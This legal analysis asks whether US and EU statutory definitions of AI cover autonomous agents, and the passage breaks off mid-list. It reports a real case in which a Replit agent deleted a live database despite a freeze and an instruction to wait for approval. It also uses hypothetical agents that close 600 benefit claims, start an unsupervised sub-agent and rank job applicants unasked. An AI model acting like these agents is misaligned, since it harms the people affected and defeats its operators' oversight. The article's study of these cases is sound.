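# Do legal definitions of AI as an aid to people cover autonomous agents?

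## How laws define AI, and how to test a definition against an agent

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) is the clause in a statute or regulation that determines which software the rest of the text governs. Many of these clauses describe AI as software that helps a person by supporting a decision, working towards objectives a human has set, or serving as a tool. That was a fair description of most AI in 2018, when the US Congress first took up a definition, because a model usually produced a score or a forecast for a person to use. Companies now also sell AI agents, which carry out whole tasks, spend money and change files without anyone checking each step. Privacy, medical, financial and contract law differ on whether the older wording covers these agents.

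### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a browser, an account or a piece of code, without anyone approving each step. Suppose a traveller stores a credit card with a booking agent and types "Book a return flight from Denver to Boston, 12 to 15 May, for under $400." The agent passes this request to a language model, along with a list of available tools. The model produces a plan (search fares, drop those over the limit, compare times, pay) and then a line of text requesting the search tool. An ordinary program reads that line, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model produces the next request. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of legal definitions, describes this cycle as a loop that repeats until a stopping condition is met.

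In this run the first airline's page fails to load, so the model next requests a different seller, a step that nobody's instructions included. The search there finds a non-refundable ticket at $362 with a change in Chicago. The model requests payment, the program submits the card, and the traveller learns of the purchase from a confirmation email. The traveller chose the goal and the price limit, but no person approved this particular ticket.

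The example is invented but ordinary. *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis of a bill on agents by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes press reports of travel companies testing agents that watch prices and book with the customer's card. It also describes a worse case from July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the agent, had declared a freeze on changes and told it not to proceed without human approval. Such an instruction is only more text in the model's input. There is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve an output before it takes effect, only if the surrounding program blocks the action until that person approves it.

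Plenty of older software also acts without approval. A bank's standing order, for example, pays the rent every month without anyone reviewing it. People usually call the standing order automatic and the agent autonomous. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the difference is that earlier automated systems follow a path that a programmer fixed in advance, while an agent's plan comes from a probabilistic model during the run, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. Because both act without human review, a statute based only on whether a person reviewed the action will treat them alike, as some of the oldest law on unattended software does.

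### The definition and the scope trigger

A company has duties under an AI law only if its software meets the law's definition of AI. Most of these laws set a further condition, or scope trigger, which may be the kind of decision at stake, the size of the company, or where the affected person lives.

This point recurs throughout *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for legislators from Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme. In it, Garcia writes that companion terms such as "deployer" (the person or company that puts an AI system to use, as distinct from the one that built it) or "consequential decision" often do the most to determine whom a law covers and when.

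A system can meet a law's definition without triggering its duties, as one of the handbook's cases shows. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a US bill that did not pass and that its sponsors reintroduced in 2025, defined an automated decision system as nearly any software or process whose computed result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". Critics complained that this would cover a spreadsheet. Cavello replies that it should, since people use spreadsheets to make consequential decisions. The drafters instead narrowed the bill by limiting it to large companies and to "critical decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. The flight-booking agent would probably meet the definition but trigger no duty, because buying an air ticket is not on the list. If a large landlord used the same software to sort rental applications, the duties would apply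 without any change to the code.

The exact wording of a legal definition has also become more important in the United States. Until 2024, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, and Cavello and colleagues conclude that legislators can no longer count on agencies to fix an imprecise definition later.

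### Three kinds of definition

For the purpose of testing them against agents, definitions differ most in the place they give to a human being.

An assistive definition describes software by the help it gives to a human decision, task or goal. The best-known American example is the phrase "human-defined objectives", from a 2020 federal statute. Legislators still copy it. In 2026, when agents were already on general sale, the Mississippi Legislature sent the governor *House Bill 1723*, which contains a definition that repeats the federal wording almost exactly.

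A replacement definition applies only where software acts or decides with little or no human involvement. California's privacy regulations, for instance, cover technology that serves to "replace human decisionmaking" in whole or substantial part. This wording suits unattended agents well, but a company can avoid the definition by adding a human reviewer who does as much reviewing as the rule requires.

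An autonomy-neutral definition applies whatever the degree of human involvement. Texas adopted one in its *Business and Commerce Code*, effective 1 January 2026. It covers any machine-based system that "for any explicit or implicit objective" infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and it does not mention humans. California's general definition of AI is also autonomy-neutral, since it explicitly describes a system that "varies in its level of autonomy".

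Some texts are harder to classify. California requires its Department of Technology to keep an inventory of high-risk systems that state agencies use to "assist or replace" human discretionary decisions. Because the clause covers both assisting and replacing, the degree of human involvement is irrelevant, and the clause is in effect autonomy-neutral. It still assumes that there was a human decision to assist or replace, which may be hard to show for a task that no official ever performed.

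### Four families of wording

Cavello and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws which define AI "almost invariably" take their wording from one of four families of definitions. Their evidence is mainly American, though, and many texts mix the families.

The oldest definition comes from the US defence authorisation act of 2018, which offered five alternative descriptions of AI. One covers systems that operate without significant human oversight, and another expressly includes an "intelligent software agent". Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's entry on the definition, points out that the drafters wanted a common vocabulary for budgets and organisation inside the Defense Department. Later lawmakers borrowed the text for regulation, where its vagueness does more harm.

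The largest family of definitions comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that defined an "AI system" in 2019 and revised the definition in 2023. The federal statute of 2020, the EU's AI Act and the Texas code all belong to this family. A third family, built around the "automated decision system", comes from the 2019 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act and focuses more on the effect on people than on the technology. The fourth comes from the EU AI Act and concerns "general-purpose AI" models and the breadth of tasks they can perform. It has little to do with how an agent behaves, because it covers the model, and the same model can run in a chat window or in a loop with access to a credit card.

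A definition's origin does not determine which of the three kinds it is. The OECD family includes both assistive and autonomy-neutral definitions, because the 2023 revision replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". The handbook's contributors disagree about whether this was an improvement. Christine Custis thinks the new phrase may fit agents better, because a human may not always have defined their objectives. Margaret Mitchell objects that it is obscure and leaves out the human developer. In her example, a person asks a machine for a sandwich. The machine may generate the goal of fetching bread, but that goal follows from one the person stated. The flight purchase has the same structure, so whether its objectives count as human-defined depends largely on whether a court would look at the traveller's request or at the steps the agent takes to fulfil it.

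### The missing definition of an agent

A legislature could avoid these puzzles by defining agents directly, but so far almost none has. Osmond and Jego compared eleven texts from public bodies, companies and scholars and found no widely adopted, binding definition of "agentic AI", the common term for systems that work as agents. In *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), the law firm Baker McKenzie found few American statutes or rulings that mention AI agents explicitly. It thinks, however, that a federal definition of "electronic agent" in contracting, from 2000, is broad enough to include them.

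Osmond and Jego also argue that current descriptions of agents repeat the same kinds of technical errors. They object mainly to words that describe software as if it were human. The government of New South Wales writes that agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously", whereas a language model predicts the next fragment of text. They fear that a regulator who believes in machine judgment will try to govern that judgment and neglect the permissions an engineer gave the program. They fault the European Commission and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, for reserving the word "agentic" for groups of coordinated agents, because a single model in a loop with write access to a live database can do serious damage. They also consider it misleading to say that agents "learn" and "remember", because the model usually does not change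 after release, while the program feeds stored text back into its input. They reject the phrase "levels of autonomy", which the EU and the US standards institute NIST both use, because they think a model either runs in a loop that executes its output or does not, which is a difference of structure rather than degree.

Much of this is sound engineering, but it is weaker as a criticism of the law. Only one of the eleven texts, the EU AI Act, is binding legislation. The others include a press release from the Bank of Singapore and an academic working paper, neither of which was meant to serve as a statute. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition describes an "autonomous" system that does "planning" with "minimal human intervention", which is close to the language they criticise. Their objection to levels is also hard to reconcile with their account of autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation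 step between the model's output and its execution. A developer can require that confirmation for every tool call, for payments only, or never, so human involvement varies by degree even once the loop is in place. They also claim that an agent's written instructions, along with its permissions, strictly limit its behaviour. In the case of Lemkin's database, the instructions failed and the permissions determined what the agent could do.

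The deeper disagreement is over whether a definition should describe how AI works. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the lack of any mention of agents in the EU AI Act as deliberate, because the legislature defined AI systems by function to avoid rewriting the text for each new architecture. The California Assembly committee took the same view of Senate Bill 1106, which would have put the first definition of agentic AI into American law. The bill's earlier wording shows how a definition that follows the engineering closely can exclude agents. It covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning systems with an element of chance in their output, and required three capabilities at once. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out that the definition would not cover an agent that could execute tasks and use outside services but could not leave its own network.

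The amended text describes a system that breaks goals into tasks, adjusts to results without waiting for the user's consent, and acts in the world, for example by "making purchases". It fits the flight-booking run almost exactly, but it is not law. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0, but an Assembly committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1106* (2026). A federal bill is still in draft. In *AI AGENT Act* (2026), Senator Warner's office describes an agent as a system that makes decisions "with minimal human oversight in service of a defined goal". This description combines replacement and assistive language.

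### Four questions for a definition

Until such a bill passes, lawyers have to judge agents by definitions written for other software. They can use four questions to find where those definitions fit agents and where they don't.

One test is whether the definition's words describe the system. The Texas definition requires inference from inputs to outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The flight agent does this on every pass through its loop, but a standing order does not, because it infers nothing. On this test, definitions are more often too broad than too narrow.

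One test is whether the text assumes a human who is absent. A clause may mention a person who sets objectives, reviews a recommendation or makes the final decision. If nobody does so when the agent acts, the clause may not apply, or a court may assign that role to someone involved earlier, such as the traveller who typed the instruction or the company that wrote the software.

Many definitions list kinds of output, such as decisions or recommendations, and an action such as a purchase is not obviously any of them. Cavello notes that the 2022 bill never defined "decision". A lawyer could read the word as a mental process, which software arguably never has, or as an outcome with consequences, which the $362 ticket plainly is. Cavello favours the second reading and cites the sponsors' publicity as evidence that they meant to include systems that act, but concedes that the rise of agents may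 require new wording.

An agent cannot bear the duty unless the law makes it a person, and *Law at the Speed of AI* observes that the technical notion of an agent requires neither legal personality nor legal authority to act. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) lists a California act of 30 September 2026 that excludes AI systems from the meaning of "person" in the state's public-records and open-meetings statutes, among others. For the Boston ticket, the duty could instead fall on the traveller, the company that ran the booking service, or the developer of the model. These roles can be hard to separate. Osmond and Jego describe a company that takes a freely downloadable model, builds the loop around it and gives it access to a live database. The model's developer made none of the choices that turned it into an agent, and they argue that the EU AI Act, which distinguishes the provider who develops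 a system from the deployer who uses it, does not make clear who is then liable.

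## US federal law: "human-defined objectives" and "without significant human oversight"

US federal law has two general definitions of AI in force. The first describes software by its "human-defined objectives", and the second expressly mentions software that works "without significant human oversight". An agent given a broad instruction easily meets the second definition, but whether it meets the first depends on how one interprets "human-defined".

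The phrase "human-defined objectives" comes from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress enacted on 1 January 2021. The definition, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), covers machine-based systems that "can" produce certain outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The outputs may be predictions, recommendations or decisions, as long as they influence a real or virtual environment. Under the definition, these systems use machine and human inputs to perceive their environments, turn the perceptions into models through automated analysis, and "use model inference to formulate options for information or action". The definition is assistive because a person supplies the objectives at the start, and the word "options" suggests that a person chooses among them at the end.

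The older definition is section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018. It has five limbs, and a system needs to meet only one of them. As Cavello and colleagues reprint it, the section includes:

1. a system that "performs tasks under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or one that learns from experience and improves with data;
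2. a system that solves tasks for which a person would need perception, planning, communication or similar abilities;
3. a system whose designers meant it to think or act like a human;
4. a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
5. a system meant to act rationally, such as a robot or "an intelligent software agent" that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, deciding and acting.

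The opening words of limb 1 are replacement wording, and on their own they would exclude an agent if a person approved its every step. The other limbs do not mention oversight, so section 238(g) as a whole is autonomy-neutral. Limb 5 also does not specify whose goals the software achieves. The 2020 act defines AI with "means", which normally limits a definition to what it describes, while section 238(g) uses "includes", which normally allows a definition to cover more than it lists.

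### Where "human-defined" came from

Congress took the phrase from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a non-binding standard that the United States joined. The Recommendation used a two-sentence definition, but Congress followed a longer version by the group of more than 50 experts who did the preparatory work between September 2018 and February 2019. That version appears in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*.

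Congress copied the experts' definition closely but not exactly. It replaced "and/or" with "and" in the phrases "machine and/or human-based inputs" and "real and/or virtual environments". It mentioned only automated analysis, although the experts also allowed for models that people build manually. It also left out the experts' last sentence, which described AI systems as operating "with varying levels of autonomy". These changes are all relevant to how literally a court should read the rest of the definition.

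On 8 November 2023, the OECD adopted a change to "explicit or implicit objectives". It explained that a developer sometimes programs an objective directly into a system, but an objective may also be implicit in a set of rules, or the system may be able to learn new ones. One of its examples is a self-driving car with rules about traffic lights, which serve to protect lives although nobody has programmed that aim into the car. Another is ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback on its answers.

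The OECD's *What is AI?* (2024) sorts objectives into four overlapping kinds: explicit and human-defined, implicit in rules, implicit in training data, and not fully known in advance. When objectives are implicit in training data, the engineer may not know which ones the model has learned. In *OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Aspen Digital handbook, Custis adds Anthropic's "constitutional AI", in which AI models supervise the development of another model according to principles that people wrote. Custis suggests that a principle is at least one step more abstract than an objective.

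Most of this concerns how a model acquires its objectives in training. The OECD only briefly mentions the steps an agent chooses after a user gives it a task, remarking that some systems develop "implicit sub-objectives" and sometimes set objectives for other systems. In the same passage, it maintains that people can always trace a system's objectives back to the human who began its development. The revision therefore responded more to generative AI than to agents, and the OECD presented it as a clarification. The EU and several American states adopted the new wording, but Congress has not changed 9401(3).

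### A goal and the sub-goals nobody named

Suppose an official at a federal benefits office gives an agent access to the case files and an email account, and types "Cut the backlog of disability claims by a third before 30 June." The agent finds that nearly half the claims are waiting for medical records, so it adopts the aim of obtaining them and writes to the clinics. Many clinics don't answer. With the deadline close, the agent adopts another aim, clearing inactive claims, and closes the files of 600 applicants whose clinics haven't replied in 21 days. It also starts a second agent to write the closure letters and gives it instructions that no person has seen.

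The official defined one objective. On a narrow reading of 9401(3), a human must define each objective the software pursues, so the agent falls outside the definition once it starts clearing inactive claims. On a broad reading, the official's instruction is enough, and everything the agent does afterwards is a choice of means. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says an agent makes and adjusts plans when a user has not clearly defined the actions needed to accomplish a goal. This description fits the broad reading because the goal still comes from the user.

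The text supports the narrow reading. Courts try to give every word of a statute some effect, and "human-defined" would have almost none if any human in the system's history counted, because every system has one. When Congress wrote the 2020 act, section 238(g) already mentioned software agents and systems that work without significant human oversight, but Congress repeated neither phrase. It also dropped the sentence on autonomy. Nathan Walker, who wrote the handbook's entry on the act, thinks that "human-defined objectives" fails to account for agents, since developers increasingly design them to set their own intentions. Walker proposes changing the text to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives". That change would cover the benefits agent, which implies that the present wording may not.

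Even so, the broad reading fits the sentence better. In the definition, people supply the objectives and the machine produces the output, which includes decisions. Writing to the clinics was a decision about how to meet the official's target. The OECD's experts used the words this way before Congress borrowed them. *How artificial intelligence works* illustrates their 2018 description with a self-driving car whose objective is to get from A to B safely, and it classes braking and accelerating as decisions. The OECD also lists game-playing systems and planning algorithms under "explicit and human-defined" objectives, although a planning algorithm often works by breaking a goal into smaller ones. If people had to define each smaller goal, the 2020 definition would exclude a lot of software that was called AI long before language models existed.

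The word "can" also matters, because a system meets the definition if it is able to make decisions for human-defined objectives, even when it is pursuing something else. The benefits agent can do so, and was doing so when it closed the files. The agent that wrote the letters can too, since it could have taken the same instructions from a person. Because the definition classifies systems rather than individual actions, this argument holds even if a model picked up an unintended tendency in training.

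A court also cannot apply the text quite literally. Congress changed "and/or" to "and", so a strict reading would exclude any program that perceives only a virtual environment, including most chatbots and most agents. The absence of the sentence on autonomy does not create a requirement of supervision, because that sentence described AI systems without setting a condition.

Executive practice also provides some evidence that the definition of AI in 9401(3) is not limited to systems that keep to objectives a human has set. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, used that definition. The order singled out certain powerful models for attention, including those that pose a serious risk by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

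The purpose of the 2020 act also supports reading the definition to cover agents. Its chapter of the US Code creates a coordinating office, an advisory committee, research institutes, and AI programmes in the Commerce and Energy Departments. Congress had little apparent reason to leave agents out of a national research effort. Where a state has copied the wording into a consumer protection law, the narrow reading would perversely let a company escape its duties by supervising its software less. A company facing a penalty would reply that it is entitled to fair notice, and that the legislature chose to write "human-defined" after the OECD had dropped the phrase. This argument is stronger against a statute drafted in 2026 than against one from 2020.

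So the broad reading is stronger, but no court appears to have adopted either one. The handbook's entries are meant to record how courts have treated each definition, and Walker names no decision on the 2020 text. The act mostly sets up offices and funds research, which gives people little to sue over. A first ruling is more likely to come from a state that has put the phrase into a law with penalties.

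Congress could also settle the question by writing a broader definition into law. S. 4495, a Senate bill from the 2023–24 Congress that did not become law, used the 2020 definition of AI and added all five parts of section 238(g). Under that text, the benefits agent would count as AI no matter who had defined its objectives.

### The executive branch's reading

The executive branch has expressly addressed autonomy, but only for the definition of AI in section 238(g). In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies manage their money and technology, issued a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. In April 2025, under a new president, OMB rescinded it and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation,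 Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Both memoranda use the section 238(g) definition and attach the same four notes on how to interpret it.

In a note, OMB reads the definition to include systems that are "fully autonomous, partially autonomous, and not autonomous", and systems that operate "both with and without human oversight". The sentence is identical in the two memoranda, although the second administration rewrote much of the surrounding policy. On this reading, an agency cannot take a system outside the definition by adding a reviewer, which limb 1 might otherwise seem to allow.

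Another note excludes robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed office routine) and any other system whose behaviour follows only "human-defined rules". Human-defined objectives bring a system within the 2020 act, whereas following only human-defined rules takes it out of the OMB memoranda. The benefits agent is covered because it worked out for itself which files to close. M-25-21 would not apply to a simple script that closed every file after 21 days of silence, even though the script would do the same harm to the same 600 people. But OMB also specifies that no system is too technically simple to count as AI.

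OMB wrote these notes for its own memoranda, and since *Loper Bright* a court need not defer to them. The notes show that officials of both administrations treat supervision as irrelevant to whether something is AI. They do not interpret "human-defined objectives", a phrase that section 238(g) doesn't contain.

A commenter on the 2023 draft complained that OMB's definition was too narrow and did not match Executive Order 14110, and Walker describes M-25-21's reference to section 238(g) as incorrect and the definition as outdated. OMB had already explained its choice in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024). The AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to write the guidance, refers to section 238(g), and OMB wanted the guidance to match the Act. That is a good answer, and it means the inconsistency began in Congress. The older definition in section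 238(g) is also the safer choice for agents, because applying it does not require determining who defined the objectives.

### What depends on each definition

The 2020 definition governs the National AI Initiative and its research programmes. Walker counts six executive orders from 2023 to 2025 that use it, including Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, in which President Trump set a policy of removing barriers to American leadership in AI. M-25-21 helps carry out that order but uses the definition in section 238(g), so a federal official can work under both definitions at once. Whether an agent qualifies matters little for the order itself, because it sets policy for officials and does not regulate software.

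Section 238(g) has more practical consequences. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, and disclose any waivers they have granted from the risk rules. Congress wrote the definition for the Defense Department, but M-25-21 does not apply to AI inside national security systems, so much of the definition's effect is in civilian offices.

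The purchasing rules in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) cover both software built mainly for AI and AI capabilities integrated into other systems. But the statutory definition of "AI system", which OMB quotes in M-25-21, excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as word processors and map navigation. Vendors now build agents into ordinary office software. Whether the exclusion covers such an agent depends on how common the product is, not on how much the agent does unsupervised.

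The heaviest duties in M-25-21 apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal or otherwise significant effect on matters such as health, credit or access to government services. OMB presumes that AI used in this way to decide claims for federal benefits is high-impact, so the benefits office would have to test its agent before using it, write an impact assessment, and have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review that assessment. It would also have to monitor the agent, train its operators, and give applicants timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. If an agency cannot properly reduce the risks, it must stop using the system.

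None of this requires a human to be involved in every step. M-25-21 requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", and according to a footnote, an automated safety mechanism may have to act before anyone could approve the action. The 600 applicants would get their human review after the agent had closed their files. The earlier M-24-10 also required agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of the AI in favour of a human, but the seven practices in M-25-21 do not include that option.

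The trigger also keeps some assistive wording, since an output that serves as a "basis" for a decision suggests an official who reads it and then decides. M-24-10's definition of safety-impacting AI also covered output that "produces an action", but OMB left those words out of M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI. The omission probably makes little difference. When the benefits agent's model issues a request to close a file, that request is its output, and the surrounding program closes the file because of it. M-25-21 also counts the risks of AI whether the AI "merely informs" a decision or fully automates it.

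## The EU AI Act: "varying levels of autonomy"

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines an AI system without specifying who sets its objectives. Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" which, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs. The wording on objectives follows the OECD's 2023 revision, so the American dispute over "human-defined" does not arise. The definition does not depend on how autonomous a system is, so agents meet it without much difficulty. Applying the Act's heaviest duties to them is harder, because those duties depend on the purpose for which a company sold the system, and a general agent may do things that nobody had in mind at the time of sale.

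### The seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A general office agent can illustrate how the elements apply. A company connects the agent to its mailbox, calendar and shared files so that it can do whatever clerical work the staff give it.

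Nobody will dispute that the agent is "machine-based". The Commission applies that phrase to anything that computes, including quantum and even biological computers.

The Commission sets a low minimum level of autonomy and no maximum. It describes a range from systems in which a person operates every function by hand to systems that work without any human involvement, and it excludes only systems "designed to operate solely with full manual human involvement and intervention". A program that needs a person to type in its input still qualifies if it produces an output that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified". An ordinary chatbot meets this requirement, and so does the office agent, whether or not it asks permission before sending each email.

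An agent can act on delegated authority and still be independent under the guidelines. Another sentence in them counts delegation through automated controls as "indirect" human involvement, and a lawyer might argue from it that such an agent is never independent. That argument fails because the exclusion requires full manual involvement, and one of the Commission's own examples of an independent system is an expert system to which people have delegated a process.

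Adaptiveness is optional, since the Act refers to systems that "may" exhibit it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that agents satisfy every element of Article 3(1) and counts an agent's stored memory and its adjustments in response to feedback as adaptiveness. Osmond and Jego would dispute that these count as adaptiveness, but the Act covers the agent either way.

The Commission's account of objectives is more useful. Like the OECD, the Commission recognises objectives that nobody programmed, and it says these may arise "from the interaction of the AI system with its environment". An aim that an agent adopts halfway through a task fits this description well. The federal benefits agent that decided to clear inactive claims would fit too, although it is a borderline case under the 2020 American definition.

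The Act's definition excludes ordinary software mainly by requiring that a system infer. According to recital 12, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Commission's examples of excluded software include a database filter, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a forecast that always predicts the historical average. Language models meet the requirement because they learn from data. The office agent is therefore AI under the Act, while a bank's standing order and a mail rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" are not.

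It is harder to tell whether older planning software meets the Act's definition of AI. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, but elsewhere it excludes established optimisation methods and classical heuristics, such as those in a traditional chess program. An agent that relied on this kind of planner, with no trained model, could fall inside or outside the definition.

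The remaining two elements are the system's outputs and the environments they influence. Article 3(1) lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but the words "such as" leave the list open. The Commission describes a decision as the result of "a fully automated process" that changes something in the system's surroundings without human intervention. It also says that a recommendation becomes a decision once software applies it automatically. This largely settles whether an action counts as an output. When the office agent books a room or deletes a file, it carries out a decision in the Commission's sense. The "virtual environments" that a system can influence include data flows and other software.

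### The Commission's answer and Lagodinsky's challenge

The European Commission concludes in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated answer on its help site for companies, that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The rules for systems and models therefore apply to agents too, although agents are not a separate category.

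The Commission says an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and qualify as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. It says it cannot be more precise because "AI agent" has no legal definition and people use the term for different things. It calls its regulatory thinking "only preliminary at this stage".

In November, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the current definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. Henna Virkkunen, the digital policy commissioner, had offered "preliminary observations" that left people wondering whether agents always qualify as AI systems. MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*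 records a similarly hedged statement from her.

The Commission has the stronger argument on the text of Article 3(1). The list of outputs is open, and the Commission's own guidelines treat a decision that takes effect automatically as an output. Its reason for calling an agent a system is weaker than its conclusion, because an agent started by another program may have no interface in the everyday sense. Such an agent still has a program that runs the loop and a set of tools, which make it more than a bare model. The word "typically" seems to reflect how loosely people use "agent", and does not point to any kind of agent that falls outside the definition.

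Bertuzzi also reported a different doubt, which was whether the Act's risk-based rules always apply to agents. That one is much better founded.

### From definition to duty

Meeting the definition brings few duties by itself. The European Commission expects the Act to impose no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems. For agents, the Commission points to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to systems intended to interact with people or generate content. The company that makes the underlying general-purpose model has separate duties. It has further obligations if the model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can consider the model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it does.

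The demanding requirements, including risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity, apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as certain medical devices. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. Annex III includes the recruitment and selection of job applicants but not, for example, share trading.

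These requirements do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

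Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The guidelines on the definition distinguish this purpose from the system's objectives, which are internal to the system, such as answering questions accurately. The intended purpose concerns the setting in which the provider means people to use the system. An agent can acquire new objectives while it runs, but its intended purpose comes from documents the provider wrote earlier.

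### An office agent that starts ranking applicants

Suppose a furniture company with 60 employees subscribes to the office agent. The office manager types "Sort out the shared inbox and get everything ready for Monday's meetings." One of the meetings is about hiring a warehouse supervisor, and the inbox contains 140 applications. The agent files the CVs, acknowledges each application and finds free times for interviews. Then, although nobody asked it to score anyone, it compares every CV with the job advertisement, scores each applicant out of 100 and shortlists the top 12. On Monday the hiring manager reads the shortlist, invites six people from it and never opens the other 128 files.

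The software would clearly be high-risk if the provider had sold it for this purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* sorts agents into nine categories by what they do, and it treats an agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates as high-risk however its provider describes the technology. It puts personal assistants that manage email and meetings in a different category, where the main concerns are transparency and data protection. The furniture company's agent moved from the personal assistant category to the CV-screening one in one afternoon.

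The Act has no obvious way to classify the office agent as high-risk when it takes on a use its provider did not intend. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, states that the provider must assess the intended use before putting the system on the market. If that use does not include anything listed in Annex III, the system cannot be high-risk under that list. The office agent's classification under Annex III therefore depends on what its provider wrote about its intended use.

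Suppose the provider advertised an agent for "any office task". The European Commission proposes to treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. Under this approach, the agent was already high-risk when it went on sale, before the company had a vacancy.

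Suppose instead that the provider described the agent as a tool for filing, drafting and scheduling, and clearly excluded recruitment in every document. Under the draft, the agent would not be high-risk, even though it ranked the 140 applicants.

The Commission's approach to broad advertising is a sensible response to companies that market their systems for general use and rely on sweeping disclaimers, but it fits the Act's wording awkwardly. Article 3(12) refers to a use that the provider has specified, with its "specific context and conditions". The Act uses a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose. A provider that never mentioned recruitment could argue that it did not specify that use, and that foreseeability is relevant to misuse rather than to intended purpose. The approach could also make most general-purpose agents high-risk, although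 the Commission describes Annex III as a limited list that excludes most systems. The draft is not binding and may change. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the same problem as a dilemma for companies that build general agent platforms. They can restrict the intended purpose, both in their contracts and technically, or design for the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger. A company that does neither risks acquiring the obligations of a provider of a high-risk system because of what a customer does.

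It is harder to technically prevent an agent from ranking applicants than from doing most other tasks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends withholding permissions outside the model, so that an agent meant to summarise email can read the inbox but cannot send or delete anything. This works well against unwanted payments or deletions. To rank applicants, however, the office agent only had to read attachments and write a document, and it needs both abilities for its ordinary work. The provider could add a filter that detects CVs and blocks the agent from scoring them, but the filter would have to detect the task in every form it might take.

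Responsibility can also move to the customer. Under Article 25(1), a deployer that modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the obligations of a provider. If the office manager had ignored the exclusion and told the agent to rank the applicants, the furniture company would probably have taken on those obligations. But the manager gave a general instruction, and "modify" suggests that someone acted to change the purpose. The case against the company would be stronger if the manager learned where the shortlist came from and let the agent do the same for the next vacancy. For the first vacancy, there may have been a high-risk use but no provider of a high-risk system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

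### The exemption for preparatory work

Even where a system's intended purpose is on the list, Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt it if it meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
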